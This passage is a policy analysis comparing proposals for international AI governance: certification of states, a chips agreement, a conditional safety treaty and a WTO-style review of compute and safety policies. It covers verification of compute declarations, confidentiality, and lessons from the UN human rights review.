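This approach works badly for a country that cannot afford a technical regulator. The IAIO would therefore offer to monitor firms for any state that asked, while the state remained responsible for penalties. Smaller countries could then share the cost of expertise and perhaps qualify for certification sooner. This service seems the easiest part of the plan to separate from certification, since a country might want help with monitoring even if its trade did not depend on being certified.

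### Trade as the incentive

Enforcing an international agreement usually hurts the enforcer. A government that stops trading with a violator, for example, harms its own companies, so each government would prefer that others do the enforcing. The stronger version of the plan is meant to reverse this incentive by making the restrictions part of domestic law and a condition of certification, so that a government has to make a political effort to avoid enforcing them.

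A 2022 study by Hoffman and colleagues, cited by Trager and colleagues, offers some evidence that treaties are much more likely to achieve their intended effects when they are tied to trade or finance. The other successes that Trager and colleagues mention are less convincing. They report that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. But ICAO only began auditing all its members in 1999, and aircraft had improved enormously by then. They also report that 76% of countries complied with FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012, but that figure mostly reflects whether countries have passed the required laws, not whether they enforce them.

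An import ban would also be harder to apply to AI than to aircraft. A ship or an airliner is registered in a country and arrives at a known place. A customs officer looking at a circuit board cannot see which model helped design it, and a company can use a foreign model over the internet without importing anything. The researchers acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods and say export control systems would have to develop further. The ban would probably work much better on AI services sold openly under a developer's name than on ordinary goods made with the help of AI.

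Proponents believe that trade restrictions on uncertified countries would be compatible with WTO law, which lets members limit trade to protect health, safety or essential security as long as they do not discriminate arbitrarily. An agreed international standard would strengthen that defence. An uncertified country might still argue that its competitors had written the standard to keep it out.

### Doubts about the plan

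Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the IAIO could be harder to run than the IAEA. The permanent members of the Security Council all want to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, but their interests in AI regulation diverge more, and some might use monitoring to learn what a rival's companies can do. The researchers therefore leave open whether the IAIO should be part of the United Nations, an independent non-profit body or a partnership between governments and private organizations. They suggest reserving board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for leading nuclear states.

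Setting standards could also expose secrets. To choose a sensible compute threshold, officials need to know roughly what a developer can now achieve with a given amount of compute. A company that could train models with a tenth of the usual compute would not want foreign officials to know, and its government might not either. The IAEA handled a similar problem with intelligence reports through non-disclosure agreements, limiting access to a few staff, and briefing its director general privately. A state could also recommend a standard to the IAIO without explaining why it was necessary, though the researchers expect this would persuade fewer governments. They think such procedures would help but not solve the problem.

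The stronger version could also fail if a key state left. Enforcement is automatic, so if the United States withdrew, every remaining member's own law would require it to refuse American AI products. Few governments would keep such a law for long, because so much of the world's AI compute is in the United States. The researchers warn that the departure of a few key markets could start a cascade that weakens or ends the agreement.

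Events have also undermined the plan's assumption, made in 2023, that countries would probably introduce licensing and liability rules for AI within a few years. The researchers wanted governments to agree on the structure of the new regime within six months of a global summit, but the World Internet Conference describes the results of the AI summits since then as voluntary. The United States still has no federal law of the kind the IAIO would examine.

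Some researchers doubt that any plan of this kind is feasible soon. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) surveys proposals made since 2023 and summarises sceptics' views. Klein and Patrick, for example, point to geopolitical rivalry, the different approaches of the United States, China and the EU, and the time it takes to negotiate and ratify agreements. They expect short-term progress to come from non-binding agreements and shared norms.

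### An agency for AI and a treaty for chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes four institutions that could develop from existing policy. The first is national regulation of the largest training runs, with risk assessments beforehand and safety tests before release. The second is an International AI Agency, which would write common standards, monitor whether companies and countries follow them, and help spread the benefits of AI. The third is a Secure Chips Agreement, which would limit sales of the most advanced AI chips to states that meet the agency's standards. The fourth is a joint project in which the United States, its allies and private companies would carry out the largest training runs.

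The chips agreement follows the model of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, whose members may not export nuclear material to states that lack IAEA safeguards. It would cover only state-of-the-art AI chips, which make up roughly one in 400,000 chips. Belfield expects the threat of losing access to these chips to work because each generation goes out of date so quickly that a country with a stockpile but no new supplies would still fall behind.

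He contrasts his proposed agency with jurisdictional certification because the agency would monitor firms and facilities, and might eventually inspect data centres, but he calls the difference a spectrum. In practice the two plans have a lot in common, since to decide who may buy chips, the agency would have to judge whether a country's regulation was good enough, which amounts to certifying the state.

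An import ban would need most large markets to take part, or uncertified companies will sell elsewhere. A chip ban would be easier to start because it needs only the few places that control the supply chain, which Belfield lists as the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. But it would also give those suppliers a great deal of power over everyone else. Belfield expects critics to object that the agreement would unfairly divide countries into haves and have-nots, as they do with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Big chip buyers with little regulation, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, might resent it. The agreement would also give states a stronger reason to smuggle chips, build their own or find ways to train models with less compute.

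The United States already denies China the most advanced chips, so withholding them is not much of a new threat. Belfield argues that his agreement would at least offer China a way to regain access if other states could verify its assurances, although he thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies without China. Jurisdictional certification would offer China even less. Trager and colleagues say that a certificate would probably be necessary but not sufficient for buying chips, because governments also restrict exports for other reasons. China could be certified and still be refused chips, so it is hard to see why it would submit to certification.

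Belfield's plan also assumes that the most capable models will continue to need enormous amounts of compute. He accepts that the case for the plan would be much weaker if developers found a way to build such models without that much compute.

### The conditional AI safety treaty

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would apply to all models above a compute threshold, whether built by companies or governments, for civilian or military use. Government bodies that specialise in testing AI, usually called AI safety institutes, would set and revise the threshold. They would also test models during development, with access to the models' inner workings. If they found an unacceptable risk, the state concerned would have to make the developer pause. Accredited private auditors would check each developer's security and risk management.

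The treaty would examine developers rather than national policy, but governments would have to enforce the results. To verify that they do, other states would track chip sales and look for undeclared data centres, and an international body might carry out inspections. The listed provisions include no penalty for a government that ignores a finding and lets its developer carry on, even though this would be the treaty's most important test. The researchers say that the treaty would be effective only if both the United States and China joined, and they regard trade and a share of AI's benefits as the most promising incentives for joining.

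A policy review could check for several things that this treaty presupposes, such as a national testing institute, a law that lets officials order a pause, and rehearsals of such an order. A government could sign the treaty sincerely and discover only in an emergency that it lacked the legal power to stop a company.

### A review system centred on the United Nations

The World Internet Conference's framework, dated November 2025, is the plan closest to trade policy review. A new platform under the United Nations would coordinate AI governance, set standards and oversee how states carry them out. The General Assembly would provide the mandate, and international conventions could gradually make some duties binding. One of the project's leaders, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, also helped write the proposal for jurisdictional certification.

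An appendix lists mechanisms for the platform and existing arrangements that might serve as examples. The TPRM appears three times:

| Proposed mechanism | What it would do | Other model named | Likeness to trade policy review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of participation | Assess continuously how states take part and comply, and link violations to their international reputation | The IAEA's supervision of compliance | Partial: trade reviews are public, but they do not rule on violations |
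| Hearings on decisions | Examine whether the platform makes major decisions openly and with fair representation | The Human Rights Council's review of states | Weak: the hearing would concern the platform's decisions, not a state's policy |
| Compliance review | Regularly assess how states and international organizations keep their commitments on rules, policy and development aid | The IAEA's verification and compliance mechanisms | Closest: regular and public, but aimed at compliance |

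The appendix gives each mechanism only a line or two, leaving out how often a state would be reviewed, who would write the report and whether other governments could ask questions. It also presents the TPRM as a deterrent to breaking the rules, a use that the mechanism's founding text specifically avoids. A review that damaged a country's reputation over "non-compliance" would be closer to FATF's, and governments would probably answer more cautiously.

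The World Internet Conference's plan also differs politically from the others. The Conference criticises export controls and rules made by small groups of countries. It wants poorer countries to receive technology and funding, and would give states different responsibilities according to their level of development. This would be difficult to combine with a system that withholds chips from countries with weak regulators, many of which are poor.

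### Explaining a policy or passing a test

These proposals range from having a government explain its policy and take questions from other governments to having an examiner check the policy, or a company's conduct, against a standard and announce the result.

| Arrangement | Who examines whom | Explanation or test | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| WTO trade policy review, for comparison | All members examine each member | Explanation | Published reports, questions and answers |
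| World Internet Conference framework | A UN platform examines states and international organizations | Mostly a test of commitments, with public assessment | Effects on reputation, perhaps binding duties later |
| Jurisdictional certification | The IAIO examines states | Test | Access to markets, and possibly to chips |
| Belfield's agency and chips agreement | The agency examines firms and facilities, and judges states' compliance | Test | Access to advanced chips |
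| Conditional treaty | Safety institutes and auditors examine developers | Test | The state must pause a dangerous model |

**The case for a test.** A government can explain a bad policy well, or answer questions at length without revealing what others most want to know, as China did at its 2024 trade review. A test with consequences gives a government a reason to act, and evidence from anti-money-laundering policy suggests that legislatures respond. A test result can also help a country decide whether to admit a foreign model, while a hearing transcript may not give it a clear answer.

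But experts are far from agreeing on a standard to test states against. Scholefield and colleagues found that compute thresholds in international proposals ranged from 10^21 operations, suggested by Miotti and Wasil, to 10^25, suggested by the campaign group PauseAI, a ten-thousandfold difference. They also quote the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which said in 2024 that model evaluations could not yet serve as "certification". An examiner could confirm that a country requires such evaluations, but certifying the country on that basis might suggest more safety than the evaluations can establish.

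A country could also fail a standard only because its rules look unfamiliar. China, for example, would score poorly on a literal test based on compute thresholds because it has none, regardless of what its officials do in practice. Trager and colleagues would let governments choose their own methods as long as they achieved the required outcomes. That is fairer, but outcomes are hard to measure, as FATF has found.

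Unlike certification, a review in which states explain their policies to one another can begin before they agree on what good policy is. Officials from a country with compute thresholds could ask Chinese officials how they learn about a dangerous model, and might discover that the Chinese method catches something theirs misses. Governments also risk less by joining such a review, which matters a great deal if the countries with the most compute would refuse to be assessed for certification. Many states might have no part in writing a certification standard, but they could ask questions at an open review. The World Internet Conference cites a UN count in which 118 of the 193 UN members had taken part in none of the seven main recent AI governance initiatives, and only seven had taken part in all of them.

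On present evidence, reviews based on explanation look much easier to start than certification based on tests, but certification would be worth more if it worked. Certification even depends on something like a review in its first stage, when regulators are supposed to compare their practices and agree on minimum standards. However, starting with reviews and adding certification later could make governments less candid in the reviews. They would have good reason to hold back if they thought that a candid answer today might lose them access to chips in five years.

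## How would a rule-based review of AI compute and safety policies work?

An AI review could borrow most of the WTO's procedure, including the fixed timetable, the independent factual report and the hearing open to every member. It would need more than hearings, because AI systems change too much in the three to seven years between WTO reviews. Someone would also have to check part of what each government declares, because a government knows its own tariffs but may not know how much compute is in its territory or who is using it.

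### An illustrative design

The following design is an illustration based on existing reviews. It is not a plan from any government or organization, and several of its choices could reasonably be different.

Each member would start by answering six questions:

1. At what amount of compute, or at what other point, do a developer's legal duties begin?
2. Who tests the most capable models, and do they test before release?
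3. Must developers report serious incidents to the government?
4. Who can stop a release, and has anyone ever done so?
5. Which large data centres are in the territory, and how many AI chips?
6. How many staff and how much money does the overseeing body have?

The questions are about what a government can do, whichever body does it. Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin, two policy researchers, write in the Slovenian newspaper Delo that several ministries and the internet regulator share oversight of AI in China. A question addressed to "the AI regulator" there would get only part of the answer.

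On compute, a state would list every data centre that draws more than 10 megawatts, estimate its stock of AI chips, and count the training runs above 10^25 operations since its last declaration. The cut-off for data centres is 10 megawatts because satellites reliably find sites above that size and may miss smaller ones, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). The 10^25 threshold would determine only what a state declares, so China could answer without putting a compute threshold into its law.

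Governments would have to answer every question, even if only with "none", "not known" or "withheld". The WTO's "nil" notifications serve the same purpose. Other governments would learn something useful about a country's policy if it answered "not known" to the question on chips.

The secretariat would then write the factual report from these answers and the public record. As at the WTO, the state could correct the draft but not veto it. Unlike the WTO, the secretariat would also print the state's written objections beside the passages they concern, so readers could see where the two disagreed. The hard part would be staffing, because the secretariat would need people who have tested advanced models, and AI companies pay them very well. National testing institutes could lend some of their staff, but the United States and China might not accept a draft about their own policies as neutral if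 the other country's official wrote it.

Any member could send questions to the state under review. Because a handful of governments ask most of the detailed questions at the WTO, a small panel of independent specialists would write questions on behalf of governments that lack the expertise. Researchers, companies and civil society groups could send evidence to the secretariat. The state under review would answer in writing so that reviewers could compare its answers with what it says three years later.

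Each country would have a full hearing every three years, submit a written update every year, and give notice of major changes within days. Whether large states should be reviewed more often than small ones is a separate question. Everything would be public except a closed annex for a few kinds of sensitive information.

After the hearing, the state would have six months to say in writing what it intends to do about each main point, and the secretariat would report a year later on what had changed. The state would not receive a grade or a penalty. The Financial Action Task Force's experience supports a fixed follow-up date, since most of the improvement it obtains comes before the follow-up report. However, the countries it reviews also face the threat of listing.

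A clause like the WTO's would bar members from using answers given in a review as evidence in a dispute, but a government could still use what it had learned when deciding on chip export licences. States that depend on imported chips would expect this and would probably say less about their chip stocks.

### The six questions put to the EU and the United States

A secretariat would begin with a desk study. The table shows what such a study could have found for the European Union and the United States in late 2026.

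| Question | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Where do duties begin? | 10^25 operations; the Commission can also designate smaller models | No federal threshold; 10^26 operations in California |
| Who tests models? | The developer must; the Commission may run its own evaluation | Developers; a federal centre also tests by voluntary agreement |
| Must developers report incidents? | Yes, with deadlines that depend on severity | Not under federal law; some states require it |
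| Who can stop a release? | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | No federal safety law gives this power, but export controls can block foreign users |
| What does the government know of data centres and chips? | Operators of sites from 500 kilowatts upwards report their energy use | A 2023 order required some reports, but the president revoked it in January 2025 |
| What does the overseeing body have? | More than 125 staff in 2025 | $10 million or $15 million a year, depending on the source, and no permanent head |

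Most of the European answers come from legislation. Articles 92 and 93 of the AI Act let the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself and order its provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. CSIS points out that the Act does not require outside evaluators. The energy reports come from a separate law on energy efficiency, so they show how much electricity a site uses but not how many AI chips it holds. The staff figure for the AI Office comes from the Commission itself, and the office has duties besides supervising the largest models. A reviewer would want to know how many people work on those models, how many of the models the office has tested itself, and how many incident reports it has received.

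The American answers are scattered across federal orders, voluntary agreements and state laws. The federal testing body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department and until recently called CAISI. CSIS reports that CAISSI has agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. After Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities, the White House considered a mandatory review of such models, but its June 2026 order made early access for the government voluntary.

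Incident reporting shows how quickly the American record is changing. New York's law on advanced AI, the RAISE Act, requires reports within 72 hours, while California's deadlines depend on the incident's severity. There is no federal equivalent, according to the article in Delo, and the AI safety accord that leading developers signed at the White House in September has no reporting deadline. The Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force created by President Trump, told AI labs in October to report incidents, as Stan reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). But the task force is not a regulator, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that did not report.

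Bills in Congress would fill some of the gap. Fist, Khan and colleagues describe one of them, the FRONTIER Act, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. Introduced in July 2026, it would require developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours, including those involving models they use only internally. Another bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would extend reporting to internal models that can speed up AI research unprompted. A reviewer in late 2026 could describe both bills but not count either as policy.

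The EU is ahead on most of the six questions if judged by legislation. But a review that only listed laws would omit the American testing agreements, which cover most of the leading American developers. It could also misidentify who can stop a release, because in June Washington used export controls, not a safety law, to cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models. Reviewers who asked only about safety policy could overlook this, so there is good reason to examine compute and safety policy together.

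Two governments can also give the same answer but mean different things by it. The EU and California both require incident reports, but CSIS found that American state bills define catastrophic risk by losses such as more than 50 or 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, while the EU also counts disrupted infrastructure and violations of rights. If an AI system shut down a regional power grid for a day without killing anyone, that could count as a serious incident in the EU but fall below the American thresholds.

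American delegates would have to describe, as part of American policy, state laws that their own government opposes. The strictest American rules come from the states, and an executive order of December 2025 set up a federal task force to challenge such laws in court. The review could let a state such as California submit its own written answers.

The Associated Press reported in November 2026, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, that the American testing centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and that members of Congress began asking why in August. Two unnamed former officials told the AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The administration has not explained how it will monitor the September accord. A foreign government could raise each of these points at a hearing, where a refusal to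 answer would go on record.

Even the centre's budget is uncertain. Associated Press puts it at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. The article in Delo puts it at $15 million, against almost $90 million for the British institute. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June a committee of the House of Representatives advanced a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise its funding. Asking both governments to report budget and staff in the same form would settle the figure and allow a comparison of the two bodies, since a European headcount can't be compared with an American budget.

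Ansari (2026) observes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on developers to report their own compute. This is an important weakness because none of the three has an independent technical means of checking the figures.

### Three years is a long time in AI

Anthropic estimated in June 2026 that the length of task AI systems can complete doubles roughly every four months. Task length here means the time a skilled person would need for the same work. The growth between two reviews is then:

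growth = 2^(months between reviews ÷ months per doubling)

If the length of the tasks AI models can handle doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(36 ÷ 4) = 2^9, or 512, in the three years between reviews. If a model could handle a one-hour task at the first review, its successor at the second could handle a 512-hour task, about three months of full-time work. Fist and colleagues give slower rates, with capabilities doubling every seven months in software development and every five months in cybersecurity. Doubling every seven months gives a factor of about 35 over three years.

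| Time since the facts were current | Growth if doubling takes 4 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 512 times | 35 times |
| 1 year | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 13 weeks | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 3 days | Almost none | Almost none |

These are extrapolations from a few years of tests, and Anthropic sells the kind of system it is measuring. Growth could slow if developers run short of chips, electricity or useful training data. It could also speed up if AI takes over more of the research, though Fist and colleagues think it is unclear how much difference that would make. The gap between 35 and 512 is a reason not to base a timetable on one forecast. But at either rate, a description of the leading models would be badly out of date by the next hearing.

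The policy may become outdated more slowly than the models. An official's legal power to stop a release does not weaken as models improve. But anything set to match the technology does become outdated, such as a compute threshold, a list of required tests or the budget of a testing institute. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, the compute used to train the most advanced models has doubled about every six months for the past decade. At that rate, it grows 64-fold between two hearings. The yearly update could cover only the items that depend on the technology.

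Policy can also change quickly in a single country, as it has in the United States. Under the WTO's longer timetable, the reports are thirteen weeks old by the hearing. Reports for a hearing on 3 December 2026 would have gone to the translators on 3 September, before the White House accord and before the new task force told companies to report incidents. On the day of the hearing, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the administration announced that the companies would each hire an external auditor by the end of December and have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January.

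One of three obvious remedies is to hold hearings every year, which would cut the growth between reviews to a factor of eight at the fastest rate. Yearly hearings would also be expensive, because a body with the WTO's membership would need more than six times as many hearings as the WTO's rules now require.

A duty to notify other members within days would cost much less and involve hardly any delay. But members might not comply, since many WTO members never send the notifications they owe. A government can also only pass on what its own companies have told it. The article in Delo makes this point about the incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September, which neither government can use until it gets the information from its developers. The United States could not reliably notify anyone within 72 hours while federal law sets no reporting deadline for developers.

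The third remedy is to hold an extra review when something important happens, such as the release of a new model or the opening of a very large cluster. It is hard to choose which events should trigger one. At the 2025 release rate, reviewing every notable model would mean more than one review a week for the United States alone. Under a better rule, a training run would trigger an extra review if it used ten times as much compute as any the state had declared at its last hearing. If training compute keeps growing as it has, this would happen about every 17 to 20 months in a country at the forefront, and perhaps never in most others. But the rule would miss a model that became much more capable without using much more compute.

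Notification seems the most useful of the three, provided other governments can send written questions about each notice without waiting for the hearing. The special session could be a fallback for large changes. In the illustrative design, the three-year hearing would then deal mainly with how the whole system works, and less with recent changes.

### Which declarations can outsiders check?

Suppose a state declares twelve large data centres, 400,000 AI chips and three training runs above 10^25 operations. A questioner at a hearing can ask how officials arrived at these numbers, but the answers cannot show whether the chip count is right, whether there was a fourth run, or whether a company deliberately avoided a threshold. Ansari relays an example from Pistillo and Villalobos in which a developer trains a large "teacher" model above the threshold, never releases it, and uses it to train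 a smaller model that stays below the threshold and goes on sale.

Two surveys from 2026 assess how outsiders could test such declarations. Ansari used published research to rate the readiness of twenty mechanisms, choosing the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. Koopmanschap and Barten asked how small a data centre each method could detect.

| Check | What it could test | Readiness in 2026 | Main limit |
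|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and sales records | Number of chips and their owners | Trade data usable now; a registry of individual chips is near-term | An owner's name does not reveal where the chips are |
| Electricity records | Whether a site uses as much power as its declared chips need | Usable now for rough estimates | Other industries have similar loads |
| Satellite images | Whether large sites are missing from the list | Reliable above about 10 megawatts | Weak for small or hidden sites |
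| Inspections | Which chips are at a site | Usable now | Slow, and the state must allow them |
| Cloud providers' records | Who rented how much compute | Usable now | No view of chips that developers own themselves |
| Meters built into chips | How many operations a chip performed | Needs research and development | No working prototype |

Sales records are the best starting point for counting chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. But the facilities Epoch AI had identified in a search limited to large ones held just 15% of the chips. An American cloud company may keep its chips in Texas, Ireland or Malaysia, so reviewers cannot use a list of owners to confirm how many are in one country. The researchers think that after further tracing, about a million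 chips, five times as many as Colossus had in March 2025, might still be unaccounted for.

Satellites can help locate large sites because these need unusual cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-type chips draws about 10 megawatts and typically has rows of cooling towers or large chillers that a building of its size would not otherwise need. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel. One hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container. In the one study behind the 10-megawatt figure, an image classifier found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that intelligence agencies may do better.

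A developer could still cross the EU's legal threshold of 10^25 operations at a small site that satellites would probably not pick out. An H100 performs up to about 10^15 operations per second, so 1,000 chips training at 40% of that speed would reach the threshold in about 290 days. Leading developers use far more computing power than this because they do not want to wait most of a year, so the largest models are much less likely to escape notice.

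Electricity records show whether a site is running, but a large steady load could also belong to a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites, with a combined capacity above 10,000 megawatts. Ansari found no published study that measures how often officials relying on power data would mistake other computing for AI training. The records would be more useful for checking a declared site. If a state says a data centre holds 50,000 H100 chips but the site never draws more than 10 megawatts, the state would need to explain the discrepancy.

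Inspections are technically feasible but politically difficult. Some governments fought site visits when they negotiated the anti-corruption reviews, and an AI data centre may contain trade secrets or military work. In a voluntary review, the secretariat could check every declaration against trade data and commercial satellite images, which don't require the state's permission, and visit only the sites that the state agreed to open.

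None of these methods shows what the chips have been doing. Cloud companies already record which chips each customer uses and for how long, and software has recognised AI training from such data with 95% accuracy. Nobody has systematically tested how well this works when a customer tries to disguise the training. A customer can also hide a large training run by splitting it into smaller jobs. Ansari cites a calculation that a developer could have split the training of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 operations, into 58 jobs of 10^22 operations each.

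The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a way for governments to get a second record of large training runs. A developer would notify its government before a run, and the company renting out the compute would check that notification before giving access. The government could then compare the two records. This would not work for a developer that owns its data centre, as xAI does.

Meters inside the chips would be the most direct way to answer the question, but they are years away. Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for enough of the new chips to enter use. Even if chip companies had started in April 2026, the meters would not be widespread before late 2031. Experts disagree on whether the meters can be made to work between rival states at all. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions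 of dollars to complete impossibility.

A state that wanted to hide compute could probably defeat the checks available today. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that deliberate concealment of a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips cannot be ruled out. This would be a serious flaw in a treaty that limited training, but it matters less in a review without penalties, because a government that does not want to disclose something can write "withheld" and has less reason to lie. The available checks can catch a careless count or a large site that officials did not know about.

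### What would stay secret?

States would want to protect the location and capacity of some data centres, especially any that serve the armed forces or intelligence agencies. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even these basic facts can reveal other strategic information. Companies would want to protect their training methods, their unreleased models and any test results that an attacker could learn from to misuse a model. The laws that CSIS compares often already let developers black out parts of the safety frameworks they publish.

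Fist and colleagues, at an American think tank, believe that companies could reveal more than they do. They argue that the leading American and Chinese developers already know most of the industry's general technical metrics, so publishing these would not help either side much. They would make an exception for recent breakthroughs that foreign companies do not yet understand. They would not legally require companies to publish the technical information, but would keep legal duties for matters such as risk management and incidents. The FRONTIER Act divides information similarly, with a published safety framework and confidential reports to the Commerce Department about the risks of internal models.

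An international review could use a closed annex in the same way. The state would give sensitive answers to a few members of the secretariat, who would confirm in the public report that the state had answered the question and say in general terms why the answer was secret. A state might then disclose the location of a data centre that it would otherwise leave off its list.

Nobody else could judge an answer given in a confidential annex, including the people inside the reviewed country through whom reviews may have the most influence. Critics of the nuclear safety convention already make this complaint about its confidential debates. Governments would also be tempted to put embarrassing facts in the annex along with the dangerous ones. A lawyer at the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that the US administration's appointments were pushing decisions about model safety into the realm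 of national security and secrecy.

A fixed rule about what may go into the annex would limit this. Of the answers to the six questions, it would allow only detailed test results and information on data centres and chips. A state has no good security reason to hide information about when legal duties begin, whether companies must report incidents, who can stop a release or what its testing institute costs.

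Instead of keeping its figures secret, a state could publish only totals, such as 400,000 chips at twelve sites, without saying where each site is or who owns it. This would be enough to compare countries and follow growth, but the secretariat could not check individual sites against satellite images unless it received the full list in confidence. Totals can also reveal confidential details. In a country with one large operator, the national total is that company's total. And if the total rises by 100,000 chips in a year when only one data centre opened, anyone can work out the size of the new site. Broad bands, such as 100,000 to 500,000 chips, would prevent this but would also hide a fivefold increase.

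A state could instead publish full details after a delay, once they had lost most of their commercial value. Because AI capabilities may double every four months, that could happen within a year or two. The details would still help researchers check whether earlier declarations had been honest, but they would be of little use to a government deciding how to respond to a new model. Data centre locations would remain sensitive much longer, because a data centre stays in the same place for decades.

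Engineers may eventually make some of these compromises unnecessary. With confidential computing, a security feature of recent AI chips, an evaluator could run a secret test on a secret model, and each side would learn only the result. The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks the feature already permits some forms of verification, though it is probably not secure against every method available to a state. According to Ansari, it does not yet work across several AI chips at once, while the largest training runs use thousands. The Board also suggests neutral data centres that rival governments would build and guard together.

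## Should every country be reviewed in the same way?

Every country should probably answer the same questions under the same procedure, but countries with little AI need less frequent hearings. A review can treat countries alike in five respects, and existing systems do so in only some of them.

| Element | WTO trade review | UN human rights review | IMF surveillance | Basel bank rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
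| Questions | Much the same topics for all | Whatever other states raise | Common core, the rest depends on risks | The same for all |
| Standard | None to pass | Common texts, plus the treaties each state has joined | Advice suited to the country | One minimum text |
| Frequency | Depends on trade share | The same for all | Yearly for most members | No fixed cycle |
| Procedure and reviewers | Same procedure, any member may ask | Same procedure, any state may speak | Same procedure, different staff teams | Same procedure, different expert teams |
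| Consequences | None | The state must answer each recommendation | None for the advice itself | A published grade |

Applying one rule to every country can also lead to different treatment. The WTO, for example, bases how often it reviews each member on that member's share of trade. Its rules also require members to consider the reviewed country's economic and development needs where relevant.

### The case for uniform review, and against it

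Asking every country the same questions makes their answers comparable. If sixty governments report the budgets of their testing bodies in the same form, anyone can see which ones spend almost nothing.

A fixed timetable also makes it harder to use reviews against political opponents. The United Nations Commission on Human Rights chose which countries to criticise. In 2005 Secretary-General Kofi Annan complained that governments joined it to protect themselves or to attack others. The UN replaced it a year later and introduced a review of every member.

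Weaker states are also more likely to accept questions if powerful states have to answer them too. If small countries were exempt, developers could look for lax regulation there, although, as discussed earlier, there is little evidence that developers move abroad to avoid rules. A country's position can also change quickly. xAI built the first stage of Colossus in about four months, so a country with no large data centre at one hearing could have a very large one long before the next.

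The main objection is the workload. Holding a hearing for each of the 193 UN members every three years would mean 64 hearings a year, about three times as many as the WTO's rules require. A ministry with two or three people working on digital policy would have to prepare a report, answer foreign questions and send a delegation.

Most countries also have no frontier developers to regulate. Only 13 of the 107 notable models that the UN panel counted in 2025 came from outside the United States and China, so well over 170 countries probably produced none. Most governments could give only a hypothetical answer to a question about who can stop a model's release.

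A common standard may also favour the countries whose lawyers wrote it, as with compute thresholds, which China does not use.

The workload objection applies much more to hearings than to questions. A government with no large data centre and no developer of advanced models could answer the illustrative design's six questions in a page or two. The objection about legal traditions applies to a common standard, which a review without grades does not need.

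### Human rights: one cycle for all

The Universal Periodic Review (UPR) replaced the Commission's approach. At first every UN member took part, but the United States has since withdrawn. The UN drew lots to set the original order of countries and now holds about 42 reviews a year, so each state is reviewed roughly every four and a half to five years.

Each review uses three documents: a national report of up to 20 pages, a ten-page compilation of UN information, and a ten-page summary of submissions from civil society and others. The hearing lasts three and a half hours, of which the state has 70 minutes and other governments share 140 for questions and recommendations. If 100 of them want to speak, each gets 84 seconds. The state must then say which recommendations it accepts.

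Terman and Voeten (2017), in *The relational politics of shame*, tested whether governments spare their friends. They used 41,066 recommendations, which researchers at an independent organization had sorted by topic and by the action requested. Terman and Voeten put them on a three-point scale of severity:

| Severity | Typical content | Share that states accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Praise, or a request to share good practice | 96% |
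| 2 | Encouragement of a general kind | 84% |
| 3 | A demand to change behaviour | 56% |

The study measured political closeness mainly by how similarly two countries vote in the UN General Assembly. Its models controlled for differences in human rights records and for stable characteristics of both the reviewer and the reviewed state. Recommendations were on average 0.13 points milder when two countries were one standard deviation closer. Those from formal military allies were only 0.04 points milder, and those from countries that bought arms from the reviewed state were also slightly milder.

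These differences are modest, but countries are also more likely to speak at their friends' reviews, which fills the record with praise. At Tunisia's review in 2008, less than three years before a popular uprising overthrew the president, more than 50 of the 64 speakers congratulated the government on its human rights performance, and Japan called the country a model of democracy.

States seem more likely to accept criticism from friendly countries. A state was six percentage points more likely to accept a recommendation when its relationship with the reviewer was one standard deviation closer, after controlling for topic and severity. The difference was eight points for the most demanding recommendations. States were also about five points more likely to accept a recommendation from a country that supplied them with arms.

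States do not always act on the recommendations they accept. Terman and Voeten cite a count in which states had at least partly carried out 48% of accepted recommendations by the midpoint of the cycle, compared with 19% of those they had not accepted. Governments probably accept what they already intend to do, so the gap does not show that acceptance causes action.

In *Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime* (2021), Terman and Byun find that states criticise adversaries on sensitive issues that threaten a government's power and legitimacy, and raise safer topics with friends. In an AI review, American allies might ask Washington about its testing centre's budget and leave China to ask about export controls. If chip sales affect reviews as arms sales do, countries that buy American chips would also criticise the United States less harshly, and American criticism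 of them would carry extra weight.

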